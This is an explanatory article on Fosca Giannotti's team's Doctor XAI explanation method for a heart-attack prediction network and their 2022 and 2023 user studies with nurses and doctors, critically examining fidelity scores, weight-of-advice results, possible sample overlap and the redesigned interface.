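# Fosca Giannotti's user studies of explanations in AI clinical decision support

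## Before the user studies: how Doctor XAI explains a prediction and how it was scored

A clinical decision support system is software that gives healthcare workers suggestions about a patient, such as a likely diagnosis. Many recent systems contain a neural network trained on hospital records. Such a network is a black box because people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how its parameters, perhaps millions of them, turn one into the other. An explanation identifies which parts of the patient's record led the model to its prediction. Fosca Giannotti, a computer scientist in Pisa, belongs to a team that tested how such explanations affect the people who receive them. In *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2022), the team measured how far an explanation makes healthcare workers follow a system's advice. In *Co-design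 of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2023), the team enlarged the sample and redesigned the screen. Cecilia Panigutti is the first author of both papers.

Giannotti has been a professor at the Scuola Normale Superiore since 2021, according to its profile page *Fosca Giannotti*, and has co-led the Pisa KDD Lab, a data-mining group, since 1996. She is the principal investigator of the project XAI (short for "explainable AI"), according to the European Research Council's page *Fosca Giannotti*. The council funded it with Advanced Grant number 834756, worth 2.5 million euros over five years according to the KDD Lab's *ERC Advanced Grant to Fosca Giannotti*. In the project description on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results, Giannotti promised methods that explain single decisions through logical rules, a way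 for users to assess those explanations, and case studies prioritizing health and fraud detection.

*Doctor XAI* (Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi, 2020) introduced the explanation method that both experiments later used. Giannotti is not among its authors, and the publication list in Panigutti's doctoral thesis gives the same three names. The paper's funding note does not mention the European grant, but both user-study papers do, and the project's final report, CORDIS's *Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making*, lists Doctor XAI among the project's results. The report also states that more than 200 health professionals took part in the validation work. The two user-study papers analyse answers from 28 and 41 people, so the larger figure, if it is right, must include people whose answers appear in neither.

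### Trust, reliance and two expectations

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour, because a person may distrust a system and still have to use it. Over-reliance means accepting the system's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance is harder to achieve and to measure because it requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Counting how often someone agrees with the system doesn't measure this, since a nurse who accepts every suggestion from a very accurate system will usually be right without exercising any judgement.

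Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over one's own judgement or other evidence. The European Union's AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to help human overseers stay aware of it, and the European Commission's *Article 14* describes it as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to discount advice because a machine gives it. In the literature reviewed for their 2022 paper, Panigutti and colleagues found signs of both among clinicians. Some doctors had accepted incorrect diagnoses suggested by an AI system. Others were reluctant to trust algorithms they did not understand, or feared the legal consequences if something went wrong.

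That literature gave the team two expectations about explanations. The first is that an explanation helps people match their trust to the system's reliability, which researchers call trust calibration. For example, a doctor who sees that a prediction rests on an irrelevant old diagnosis can set the prediction aside. The second is that explanations increase over-reliance on the system, as several earlier experiments had suggested. Because checking an explanation can take mental effort, some researchers had concluded that a system may need to force its users to think analytically. Both expectations allow that people will follow correct advice more readily when it comes with an explanation, but they differ on whether an explanation makes people more or less likely to follow wrong advice.

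### From a patient's record to a rule

The black box in this work is Doctor AI, a recurrent neural network that Edward Choi and colleagues published in 2016. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward from each item to the next. Doctor AI takes a patient's history of hospital visits, each recorded as a set of diagnosis codes, and ranks the diagnoses likely at the next visit. The original network could also predict the date of that visit and the medication. The Pisa team used only the diagnoses, and their version has no information about the time between visits, so it cannot distinguish admissions a week apart from admissions five years apart.

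The codes come from ICD-9, the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, which arranges them in a tree. Codes 276.1 (hyposmolality, meaning over-diluted blood) and 276.2 (acidosis) both fall under 276, disorders of fluid, electrolyte and acid-base balance. Code 276 is in the group 270–279, which is in the larger group 240–279, which falls under the root, "disease". Computer scientists call such a map of concepts and their relations an ontology. Doctor XAI differs from general-purpose explanation methods mainly in using this ontology.

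Doctor XAI only submits patient records to the network and collects the predictions. It doesn't use the network's internal parameters, so it would work on other black boxes too. In 2020, Panigutti and colleagues adopted the idea behind an earlier method called LIME, that a simple model may be able to copy a network's behaviour on patients very similar to a given patient, even if the network's behaviour over all possible patients is far too complicated to copy. Doctor XAI therefore generates many similar patients, records the network's prediction for each, and fits a simple model to the results.

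"Similar" needs a definition, and here the ICD-9 tree comes in. Take two codes and find their lowest common ancestor, the most specific category that contains both. Let h be the number of steps from the root down to that ancestor, and let a and b be the numbers of steps from the ancestor down to each of the two codes. The Wu-Palmer similarity is

similarity = 2h / (a + b + 2h).

Codes 276.1 and 276.2 are each one step below their common parent 276, which is three steps below the root. Their similarity is therefore 6 / (1 + 1 + 6) = 0.75. A code has similarity 1 with itself, and two codes that meet only at the root, such as acidosis and a disease of the oesophagus, have similarity 0. Checking only whether codes match would rate a broken wrist and food poisoning as equally different from a broken hand.

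Doctor XAI measures the distance between two visits by editing one list of codes into the other. Replacing a code adds 1 minus the similarity of the two codes, so replacing 276.1 with 276.2 adds 0.25, and inserting or deleting a code adds 1. The distance is the smallest total that any set of edits can give. Dynamic time warping then aligns two patients' whole histories, which may differ in length and pace, and gives a distance between the patients. Doctor XAI uses this distance to pick the k patients in the database nearest to the patient whose prediction it is explaining.

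Ten or so real neighbours make a thin training set, so the next step generates synthetic ones. Doctor XAI takes a neighbour, selects one diagnosis code at random, and deletes every code in that neighbour's history with the same parent. The 2020 paper gives the example of a patient with four visits:

- before: [276.1, 276.2], [276.4, 530.1], [507, 530], [276.2, 530.19]
- after masking everything under 276: [ ], [530.1], [507, 530], [530.19]

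The result is a version of the patient who never had an acid-base or electrolyte disorder, and the network's prediction for this version helps show how much that group of conditions matters. Deleting codes one by one would be clumsier, because the seven different codes in the example allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations of deletions, most of which would remove one acid-base code and leave its siblings in place. Grouping the codes by parent reduces this to 2³ = 8 combinations, each of which isolates a medically meaningful set.

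The method alters the patient's neighbours instead of the patient because altered copies of one patient might all receive the same prediction from the network, which would leave a simple model with no contrast to learn from. Starting from several different people makes a mixture of predictions much more likely.

Doctor AI labels all the synthetic patients, and the labelled set is used to train a decision tree, a model people can read that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no conditions. A decision tree takes a table with one number per diagnosis, but a patient's history is a sequence of visits. Doctor XAI therefore turns the visits in which a diagnosis code appears into a single number. An appearance in the last visit adds 0.5, in the one before it 0.25, in the one before that 0.125, and so on. A code present in the first and third of three visits scores 0.125 + 0.5 = 0.625. For a given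 number of visits, each pattern produces a different sum, so the number preserves exactly which visits contained the code.

Finally, Doctor XAI runs the original patient through the finished decision tree. The explanation consists of the conditions along the path from the top of the tree to the patient's final branch, joined by "and".

### From the rule to a sentence

In their 2023 paper, Panigutti and colleagues show a rule with three conditions for a patient for whom Doctor AI predicted an acute myocardial infarction (heart attack). Nurses could not use these conditions in their raw form, so the team wrote an algorithm that rounds each threshold to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 and attaches a stock phrase. If several conditions concern the same code, the algorithm keeps only the strictest.

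| Diagnosis | Patient's value | Condition in the decision tree | After rounding | Stock phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier coronary angioplasty, a procedure to widen a heart artery (V45.82) | 0.75 | more than 0.3125 | at least 0.25 | diagnosed at least once in the last two visits |
| Coronary atherosclerosis, narrowed heart arteries (414.01) | 0.75 | more than 0.375 | at least 0.25 | diagnosed at least once in the last two visits |
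| Polyneuropathy in diabetes, a form of nerve damage (357.2) | 0 | at most 0.34375 | less than 0.5 | not diagnosed in the last visit |

Joined together and followed by "therefore acute myocardial infarction", the phrases make a sentence that a clinician can read.

The rounding always makes a condition easier to meet, which the team acknowledges by writing that "we weaken the inequality". As a result, the sentence covers patients whom the rule excludes. A patient whose records mention the angioplasty only in the second-to-last visit has a value of 0.25, which fits the sentence but fails the decision tree's condition of more than 0.3125. A patient with diabetic nerve damage in the second-to-last and third-to-last visits has a value of 0.375, which also fits the sentence but fails the original condition. The rounding accounts for the whole discrepancy, because the stock phrases translate the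 rounded thresholds exactly. The sentence is still true of the patient on the screen, since anyone who meets the strict conditions also meets the loose ones. But a reader who takes it as a general account of when the system predicts a heart attack will think the system does so for more patients than the rule covers.

Diabetes raises the risk of heart attack, so a clinician may also wonder why the absence of a diabetic complication should count towards predicting one. The rule describes how the network's predictions vary among patients similar to this one, not what causes heart attacks, so it can be accurate about the network even if it is medically strange.

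### The scores

For the technical validation they published in 2023, Panigutti and colleagues used MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They kept the 43,697 patients who had at least two admissions with ICD-9 codes (164,411 admissions in all) and trained Doctor AI on roughly two thirds of them. To make the task manageable, they had the network predict 273 broader disease categories instead of the 8,259 individual codes. They then produced explanations of the network's predictions for 1,000 test patients with common heart conditions.

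Their main measure was fidelity: how well the decision tree's predictions agree with the network's on synthetic patients that the tree has not seen. Where there are many possible diagnoses, they computed fidelity as an F1 score, which combines two shares: how many of the tree's predicted diagnoses the network also predicts, and how many of the network's the tree recovers. It runs from 0 to 1. They compared four ways of building the neighbourhood, with or without the ICD-9 tree and with real or synthetic patients. With k = 10 neighbours the mean fidelities were these:

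| Patients that train the decision tree | Without the ICD-9 tree | With the ICD-9 tree |
|---|---|---|
| Real neighbours | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Synthetic neighbours | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Medical knowledge added 0.10 in either row, and synthetic patients added 0.07 in either column. With more neighbours (k = 30), the best variant's score fell to 0.86, presumably because the extra patients were no longer very similar to the one in question. Rule length did not change significantly with k. The decision tree matched the network's prediction for the patient in question under every condition.

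The gain from synthetic patients deserves some caution because the team tested every decision tree on synthetic patients, which gave an advantage to the trees trained on them. The gain from the ICD-9 tree looks more reliable because it also appears when both models learned from real neighbours. The table covers the prediction of many diagnoses at once, whereas the experiments with healthcare workers used a single yes-or-no prediction of heart attack. The team also tested the four methods on that prediction and saw the same ordering, but Doctor AI had predicted a heart attack for only 33 of the 1,000 patients.

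Fidelity also does not depend on how well the network predicts. For their 2020 evaluation, Panigutti and colleagues trained Doctor AI on an earlier and smaller version of the database, with 7,499 patients. Its ten top-ranked predictions captured 35.0% of the diagnoses that patients went on to receive, less than the 38.3% captured by a baseline that repeated each patient's most frequent past diagnoses. The explanations still reached a mean fidelity of 0.89, practically the same as in 2023, when the network's top ten captured 48%. Panigutti and colleagues said that good prediction was not their goal. For a clinician, though, a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction is useful only if it helps to expose the error, which a fidelity score does not measure.

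Fidelity also doesn't measure understanding, because it compares one model with another and involves no people. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more correct explanations give people a better grasp of a system. The researchers invented a classifier for wavy line charts, so that they knew exactly which stretch of each chart decided the outcome. They showed 200 participants highlighted explanations that overlapped with the true stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After a training phase, participants had to predict the classifier's decisions. They did worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the drop from 70% to 55% made no further difference, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants predicted well above chance, and a few who predicted accurately described the wrong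 pattern when asked what the classifier used. The overlap percentages don't convert into Doctor XAI's F1 scores, and the participants had no medical knowledge to bring to the task. Still, the experiment makes it unsafe to assume that raising fidelity from 0.80 to 0.90 improves a user's understanding.

Most research on explainable AI stops at such scores. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database and could identify only 128 (0.7%) that tested their explanations on people. They selected papers by keywords in titles and abstracts, so they will have missed some such tests, but they point out that even ten times as many would be only 7%.

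Like the majority, the 2020 paper on Doctor XAI evaluated its method without doctors, using 1,000 patient records. In its closing pages, Panigutti and colleagues expected that doctors who understood the black box better would make better decisions than either a doctor or the system alone.

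## The 2022 experiment: do healthcare workers follow advice more when it is explained?

Panigutti and colleagues first tested Doctor XAI on people in their 2022 experiment. They wanted to know whether an explanation changes how much healthcare workers trust a system's suggestions and how much they intend to use the system.

The team recruited participants online through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. It invited only doctors, nurses, paramedics and emergency staff who were fluent in English and had a good record in earlier studies, and paid each £6.20. Of the 31 participants, the team excluded one who failed an attention check and two whose first estimate was already 100%, which left the main measure undefined. The remaining 28 were 20 nurses, 5 doctors, a healthcare assistant, a dietetic assistant and an ambulance call dispatcher. Their mean age was 41, and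 three quarters were women. The team did not select for experience in cardiology, although the task was about heart attacks.

### Two patients and two screens

Each participant read a patient's history and estimated, from 0 to 100%, the chance that the patient would have a heart attack in the near future. The participant then saw the system's suggestion and gave a second estimate, either keeping or changing the first. Participants also rated their confidence in each estimate. They then repeated the task with a second patient and the other interface. The order of the interfaces was random.

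Both interfaces displayed the history as grey dots, one per diagnosis, grouped by hospital visit. Participants had to move the cursor over a dot to read the diagnosis. The suggestion-only interface added the system's prediction in red. The explanation interface also summarised Doctor XAI's reasons in writing and coloured some of the dots, using blue for diagnoses that had counted towards the prediction and yellow for diagnoses whose absence had counted.

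Panigutti's doctoral thesis, *eXplainable AI for trustworthy healthcare applications* (2022), describes the experiment more fully and includes the tutorial that participants read beforehand. In the tutorial's example, the system predicts "Acute MI: YES" (myocardial infarction, or heart attack) for a patient. The reasons given include that the patient had high blood pressure and no narrowed heart arteries at the last visit. Narrowed arteries are a leading cause of heart attacks, so participants saw a medically puzzling explanation before they began the task.

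The team adapted this procedure from the judge-advisor system, which psychologists have used since the 1990s to study how people take advice. One person, the judge, makes an initial estimate, receives advice and then gives a final estimate. The judge alone is responsible for the decision. According to *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, the advisor in most such experiments is another person and the question has a numerical answer, such as the number of calories in a food or the distance between two cities. In the Pisa experiment, the advisor was a neural network that could only answer yes or no.

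Panigutti and colleagues hypothesised that an explanation would make participants trust the suggestion more, feel more confident, intend more strongly to use the system, and express more trust in it. They inferred implicit trust from participants' behaviour, specifically how far they changed their estimates. They measured explicit trust, which is the trust people report when asked, by having participants rate the system's reliability, predictability and efficiency on five-point scales. They measured behavioural intention, meaning how far people say they would use the system, with questions from established surveys on the acceptance of new technology.

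### Weight of advice

The measure of implicit trust was the weight of advice. If I is a person's initial estimate, F the final estimate and A the advice, then

weight of advice = |F − I| / |A − I|.

The vertical bars mean that only the size of a difference counts, not its direction. Suppose a nurse first estimates the risk at 40%, the advice counts as 100%, and the nurse's final estimate is 58.6%. The nurse has moved 18.6 points out of a possible 60, so the weight of advice is 18.6 / 60 = 0.31. The weight would be 0 if the estimate did not change and 1 if it moved all the way to 100%. The measure is established, and *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists several medical studies that used it.

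This score suits numerical advice better than a yes or no. The team counted every "yes" as 100%, but the system never told participants that a heart attack was certain. A nurse who took "yes" to mean "more likely than not" might accept the advice entirely, move from 40% to 70%, and score only 0.5. Another nurse who started at 75% and left the estimate alone because the system agreed would score 0, the same as someone who had rejected the advice. One doctor in the experiment noticed the mismatch and asked for "a numeric assessment of how likely (as I was asked to give)".

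Because the formula uses absolute values, it also counts a move away from the advice as advice-taking. A nurse who finds the system's reasons absurd and drops from 40% to 21.4% has moved 18.6 points, so she also scores 0.31. In this experiment, a weight above 1 could only come from such a move, since nobody could go past 100%. For example, dropping from 80% to 50% gives 30 / 20 = 1.5. Explanations may well provoke these moves, because they give people something specific to disagree with. Panigutti and colleagues do not report how many participants, if any, moved away from the advice.

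### What changed and what did not

The explanation made a clear difference to only one of the four measures.

| What the team expected to rise | How they measured it | Difference between the interfaces | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit trust | Weight of advice | Median 0.31 with an explanation, 0 without | 0.002 |
| Confidence | Change in confidence from first to second estimate | Not significant | 0.869 |
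| Behavioural intention | Questionnaire | Not significant | 0.076 |
| Explicit trust | Questionnaire | Not significant | 0.881 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the explanation had no effect. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the result for weight of advice is strong for such a small sample. Despite the other three results, explanations may still affect confidence, intention or explicit trust, because an experiment with 28 people can easily miss a modest difference.

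The median weight of advice was 0 for unexplained suggestions. Since the weight cannot be negative, at least 15 of the 28 participants must have left their estimate unchanged after an unexplained suggestion. With an explanation, at least 14 changed theirs. Much of the effect may therefore lie in whether people changed their estimates at all, rather than in how much they changed them. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a meta-analysis of judge-advisor experiments, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues report that people often keep their own estimate or adopt the advice outright instead of settling in between, which would fit this pattern.

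The unexplained suggestion had unusually little influence compared with other advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combined 129 sets of data from about 17,300 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good quality. These are averages, mostly from quite different tasks, so they are only roughly comparable with a median. Still, 0.31 is close to the weight people ordinarily give a mediocre advisor's advice. The explanation seems to have raised the system's influence from almost nothing to an ordinary level, which is less dramatic than the contrast between 0.31 and 0 suggests.

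Participants used the two interfaces on "two different yet analogous patients", and the team randomised the order of the interfaces. The team does not say whether it also swapped the patients, so that each patient appeared with an explanation for some participants and without one for others. The thesis and the 2023 paper have the same wording. If one patient always came with the explanation, any difference between the patients would be mixed up with the effect of the explanation, and randomising the order would not separate the two.

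Even a small difference between the patients could matter, because the weight of advice depends heavily on the first estimate. When the advice is 100%, moving from 90% to 95% gives a weight of 0.5, while moving from 20% to 25% gives 0.06. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* also reviews earlier studies showing that people tend to give less weight to advice that is far from their own view. If one patient looked healthier at first, participants would start further from 100%, which alone could lower the weight of advice. The team may well have swapped the patients, as experimenters commonly do, but they report neither a swap nor the first estimates for each patient, so this explanation cannot be ruled out.

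### Who followed the advice, and who liked the explanation

Participants rated the explanation for qualities such as clarity, completeness, usefulness and trustworthiness. Those who rated it highly also tended to say they would use the system (a correlation of 0.67, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly) and that they trusted it (0.77). Panigutti and colleagues inferred that this type of explanation may not suit healthcare workers. They wrote that, like most explanation methods, it came from developers who wanted to debug their models, and that people therefore found it unsatisfactory and did not trust the system more because of it.

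That is plausible, but the correlations are weak evidence for it. The explanation rating includes trustworthiness, so some correlation with trust in the system is almost guaranteed. Someone enthusiastic about AI in general would also give high marks on all three questionnaires. To find out whether better explanations raise trust, the team would have needed to show people explanations of differing quality.

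The less familiar participants were with estimating the risk of a heart attack, the more they followed the unexplained suggestion (a correlation of −0.58, p = 0.001). This makes sense, since people who know less about a task have more reason to take advice. Panigutti and colleagues report no such relation for the explained suggestion, nor for any of the other characteristics they checked, such as age or how much a person enjoys mental effort. Because they tested several characteristics, the single clear correlation needs confirmation. They also mention a slight difference between professions (p = 0.025) but leave it for later work because the groups were small. The test they name for it, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, compares two scores from the same person, so it is not suitable for comparing nurses with doctors.

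The team also asked about nine other attitudes, including how useful the system would be at work and how easy it would be to use. Because they were making so many comparisons, they set a stricter significance threshold of 0.005, and none of the differences was significant at that level. Ease of use came closest (p = 0.016), with a slightly lower median for the explanation interface. Panigutti had reported this difference as significant in the thesis, which did not use the stricter threshold.

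### What participants wrote

Written comments help explain the low score for ease of use. After using the suggestion-only interface, 54% of participants asked for an explanation. "It is simple. Too simple in fact," wrote a 36-year-old nurse. Yet the explanation disappointed most people who received it. A 24-year-old doctor had expected it to make the decision easier but found too much on the screen, which made deciding "a lengthy and arduous process". Others wanted more detail, plainer language or the time between visits, which the network itself did not have. The share of participants who reported no difficulties fell from 85% with the suggestion alone to 68% with the explanation.

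More participants still commented favourably on the explanation interface (54%) than on the other (39%). A 52-year-old doctor thought that it would keep novices from making mistakes. A 36-year-old nurse thought that a tool like this could help nurses justify keeping a patient in hospital when doctors were keen to send the patient home. The experiment did not examine the use of explanations to persuade other people.

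Panigutti and colleagues were surprised by how many people seemed to feel threatened. They describe fear of being replaced by AI as the prevailing sentiment in the comments on both interfaces, and suggest it as another possible reason why the explanation did not make people more willing to use the system. They do not give a count, and not all the comments they quote clearly express this fear. A 59-year-old nurse wrote that the system "does not replace human judgement", which could express confidence as much as fear. A 39-year-old nurse came closer to the team's reading, complaining that the system takes away the thinking and the prestige that come from years of study. A 53-year-old nurse feared over-reliance instead, worrying that people might take it "as fact that the AI is correct".

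According to the thesis, the team also asked participants how each suggestion had influenced their final estimate and how they thought the system worked. Neither the thesis nor the 2022 paper reports the answers, which might have shown whether participants understood the explanation and whether they knew it had affected them.

### Did people trust the system more?

Panigutti and colleagues conclude that participants "implicitly trusted more" the interface with explanations. Giannotti (2023) presented this as the study's main finding in a talk in Buenos Aires, *The social dimensions of human-centered AI*. The slides do not mention that explicit trust stayed the same.

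This conclusion rests on earlier research in which trust and advice-taking go together. But people can also change an estimate because they have learned something about the patient. On the suggestion-only interface, participants had to hover over grey dots one by one to find, say, an old procedure on a heart artery, while the explanation interface highlighted it with a blue dot and a sentence. A nurse who had overlooked the procedure could reasonably raise the estimate on seeing it, without trusting the network any more than before. This would explain why behaviour changed but reported trust did not. The small sample and the rather general questions about trust could also explain it, and the data do not favour either account.

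It is also possible that the content of the explanation hardly mattered. The explanation interface had more text, more colour and more to explore, and any of these might have made the system seem more competent or kept people thinking about the case for longer. Researchers can check for this with a placebic explanation, which looks like an explanation but contains no useful information. If people follow advice just as much when the explanation is placebic, its content is not what persuades them. Panigutti and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with placebic explanations but did not use any in their own.

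The instructions may also have had some influence. In them, the researchers told participants that the aim was to compare two interfaces and find out which was "more valuable for clinical decision support", so participants could easily guess that the researchers hoped the explanation would make a difference. However, a wish to please the researchers should have affected the questionnaires at least as much as the estimates, and the questionnaires showed no significant difference.

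### Why the experiment could not detect over-reliance

The team noticed that people followed the explained advice more despite thinking poorly of the explanation. In the 2022 paper, they suggest that this "might be in line with" earlier findings of automation bias in medicine. Panigutti goes further in the closing chapter of the thesis, listing "the tendency of AI explanations to increase automation bias" among the things that emerged from the experiment.

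The experiment could not have found a tendency to over-rely on Doctor AI, because Panigutti and colleagues used only patients for whom it had correctly predicted a heart attack. They sensibly wanted to avoid varying accuracy as well in a small first study, and to use cases in which the patient needed urgent care, since trust matters most when something is at stake. But with these patients, moving towards the advice always meant moving towards what actually happened. If anyone relied on the system wrongly, it was the people who ignored the unexplained suggestion, and they relied on it too little.

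Two nurses could both move from 40% to 58.6% after reading an explanation, but for different reasons. One might have checked the explanation against the patient's record and found it convincing, while the other barely read it but was impressed that the system could give reasons at all. Both would score 0.31 and end up closer to the truth. Their responses would differ only for a patient for whom the system wrongly predicted a heart attack. The first nurse might then notice that the reasons were poor and stay at 40%, while the second would probably move as before. This experiment therefore can't distinguish appropriate reliance from over-reliance, even with a larger sample of the same kind.

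Panigutti and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and that they tested only one type of explanation and only correct suggestions, leaving wrong ones to future work. They hoped to repeat the experiment in person, where they expected participants to be more engaged. In the thesis, Panigutti planned a follow-up that would test wrong suggestions on experts in the task. The correlation with familiarity makes that a good choice, since the unexplained suggestion had influenced experts least.

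## The 2023 study: a larger sample and a redesigned interface

In their 2023 paper, Panigutti and colleagues reported the same experiment with more people and used the participants' comments to redesign the screen. Forty-five healthcare workers took part, and the team analysed data from 41: 11 doctors, 26 nurses, a healthcare assistant, a dietetic assistant, an ambulance call dispatcher and a paramedic. All did the same two estimation tasks as before, again with only correct suggestions.

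The median weight of advice was 0.33 with an explanation and 0.12 without (p = 0.003). The explanation again made no significant difference to confidence (p = 0.566), behavioural intention (p = 0.231) or explicit trust (p = 0.461). The team had expected behavioural intention to be higher with the explanation, but its median was slightly lower, at 3.0 on the five-point scale compared with 3.3 without it.

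### How many of the participants were new?

The 2023 study is probably not a replication of the 2022 one, although their results follow the same pattern, because its 41 participants seem to include the 28 from 2022. The team does not report an overlap. They call the experiment "our first user study" and do not cite the 2022 paper, perhaps because they submitted the journal article in March 2022, before presenting the earlier paper at its conference. The overlap is therefore an inference, but a good deal of evidence supports it.

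Both studies used the same procedure and paid participants £6.20. Both samples include exactly one healthcare assistant, one dietetic assistant and one ambulance call dispatcher, and both range in age from 24 to 65. The second sample has 13 more people than the first: six doctors, six nurses and a paramedic, or ten women and three men by gender. The second study recruited 14 more people but excluded one more because their first estimate was already 100%. These figures are consistent with the second sample including the first.

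The wording also overlaps. In 2023 the team wrote that they had discarded three participants, the same number as in 2022, but then listed four. Both papers report the same shares of people who had no difficulties (85% and 68%) and who asked for an explanation (54%), and several of the quoted comments are the same. The age of a nurse who worried that people would take the AI's correctness "as fact" is given as 53 in Panigutti and colleagues' first paper and as 3 in the second, presumably because someone dropped a digit while copying.

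If the 41 participants are the original 28 plus 13 others, the second p-value is not an independent test. The first 28 had already produced a clear result, so the larger sample was likely to show one too. Only the 13 new participants would add independent evidence, and the team does not report their results separately.

The 13 newcomers were apparently readier than the original 28 participants to follow a suggestion that came without an explanation. At least 15 of the original 28 left their estimate unchanged after an unexplained suggestion. The median for all 41 was 0.12, so at most 20 of them can have done so. That leaves at most 5 of the newcomers, which means that at least 8 of the 13 changed their estimate, compared with at most 13 of the original 28. The gap between the two medians accordingly shrank from 0.31 to 0.21, and the p-value did not fall even though the sample had grown by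 nearly half. Perhaps the explanation mattered less to the newcomers. Nearly half of them were doctors, against 5 of the original 28, and the team found a slight difference between professions in how far people followed the unexplained suggestion (p = 0.047). But 13 people are too few to establish whether profession was the reason.

### Trust in the abstract and trust in the data

In the abstract, the team reports evidence that "explanations increase users' trust in the XAI system", without distinguishing implicit from explicit trust. The finding holds only for implicit trust, since explicit trust did not differ significantly between the interfaces. The team is more careful in the body of the paper, where their first hypothesis is that participants "implicitly" trust the explained suggestion more.

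Panigutti and colleagues suggest that the mismatch may have arisen because participants were unaware that the explanation had influenced them. The weight of advice was the only implicit measure and the only one to show a significant difference. All the others depended on what participants deliberately reported.

That could be true, but the null results are weak support for it. By a standard calculation, an experiment in which 41 people each answer twice has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Suppose the change in people's trust ratings from one interface to the other has a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If the explanation raised trust by 0.2 points on average, an experiment of this size would fail to detect the increase about two times in three. Trust may therefore have risen a little, which would leave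 less of a mismatch to explain.

Even if reported trust did stay the same, participants may have been aware that the explanations influenced them. A nurse might know that an explanation had changed her mind about one patient and still rate the system's general reliability the same. The team asked participants what had influenced them, but left the answers out of the 2023 paper too.

### From complaints to a new screen

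Almost all users preferred the interface with the explanation, according to the team, who give no count. Many nevertheless found it hard to use. One liked the idea of more information but added, "I appear not to have grasped it". The first version had put the prediction, the explanation and the patient's whole history on one screen, so the team rebuilt it around progressive disclosure. This is a design principle under which an interface shows only the essentials at first and gives further detail when the user asks for it. The new interface has five steps:

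1. The home screen shows a card for each of the doctor's patients, with the patient's name and risk of a heart attack. Yellow marks the patients whom the system classifies as high-risk.
2. A button labelled "Discover more" opens the patient's basic demographic details. Participants had complained that they lacked information such as age, weight and family history.
3. "Get the explanation" brings up the system's reasons as a sentence that names the relevant diseases and when they were diagnosed, without ICD-9 codes. Participants had found the codes confusing, and one had asked for an explanation "in human language".
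4. "Show symptoms" adds a timeline with coloured dots for the diagnoses that mattered to the prediction, and nothing else. This responds to complaints about clutter. One participant had wanted to see only the codes that bear on heart disease, which is a slightly different thing, since the network may rely on diagnoses that a cardiologist would ignore.
5. The last step adds the rest of the history as grey dots, which is the original screen. The codes appear only here, when the doctor moves the cursor over a dot. The team kept this view because some participants had wanted more information about the patient.

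The redesigned interface could not meet every request. Participants had asked for symptoms, test results and the time between visits, but Doctor AI works from diagnosis codes in the order of the visits and has none of this information. It doesn't use the patient's age either, so the demographic details in the second step play no part in its prediction. A doctor who knows this can correct the prediction for a very young or very old patient, but one who doesn't may assume that it already accounts for age.

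The redesign also changes the order in which people see the information. In the experiment, participants read the history and made an estimate before they saw the system's suggestion. On the new home screen, the doctor sees the suggestion first and may never open the history. The explanation is also optional, so a busy doctor who stops at the home screen is in effect using the suggestion-only interface. The experiment's results do not apply to this design, because every participant who was meant to see an explanation got one automatically. The team would have to test separately whether doctors would request explanations often, and whether they would do so when a prediction looked wrong.

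### The uncertainty that the interface could not show

Many participants wanted to know how far they could rely on the suggestion. One pointed out that "we haven't got any success rate information", and another wanted the likelihood of a heart attack as a percentage. The team did not act on these requests. They wrote that the obstacle was the AI system and the explanation method, not the interface, because the system gave no measure of its own uncertainty. They added that explaining a prediction and explaining its uncertainty are separate tasks. Doctor XAI identifies the diagnoses behind a prediction but does not estimate the chance that the prediction is wrong.

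The final layer of Doctor AI produces a score for each possible diagnosis, but these scores need not match real frequencies. Among patients with a score of 0.8 for a heart attack, the share who go on to have one could be well below 80%. Turning the scores into trustworthy percentages, which researchers call calibration, takes extra work and further checks. This is a good reason not to show how certain the system is about an individual patient.

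An overall success rate is much easier to provide. The team had reserved 8,739 patients for testing the network, and they could have counted how many of the patients flagged for a heart attack went on to have one. In the paper, they reported the network's performance only for all diagnoses together. Showing the proportion of correct warnings on the home screen would have addressed the participant's complaint without any change to the network. It would also have given users some basis for deciding how much to trust the system, which an explanation of one prediction cannot do alone.

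The team presents explanations partly as a way to meet the European Union's AI Act, which was still a proposal when they wrote. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, the adopted Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, and to come with instructions that state their accuracy. Article 14, which contains the duty concerning automation bias, adds that the people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly. These duties apply to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). They may be reduced for medical devices, since the law firm Osborne Clarke describes a proposal from December 2025 that would apply the Act to such devices only to a limited extent. The Parliament is due to vote on the reform of the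 device rules in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

### Ten colleagues compare the interfaces

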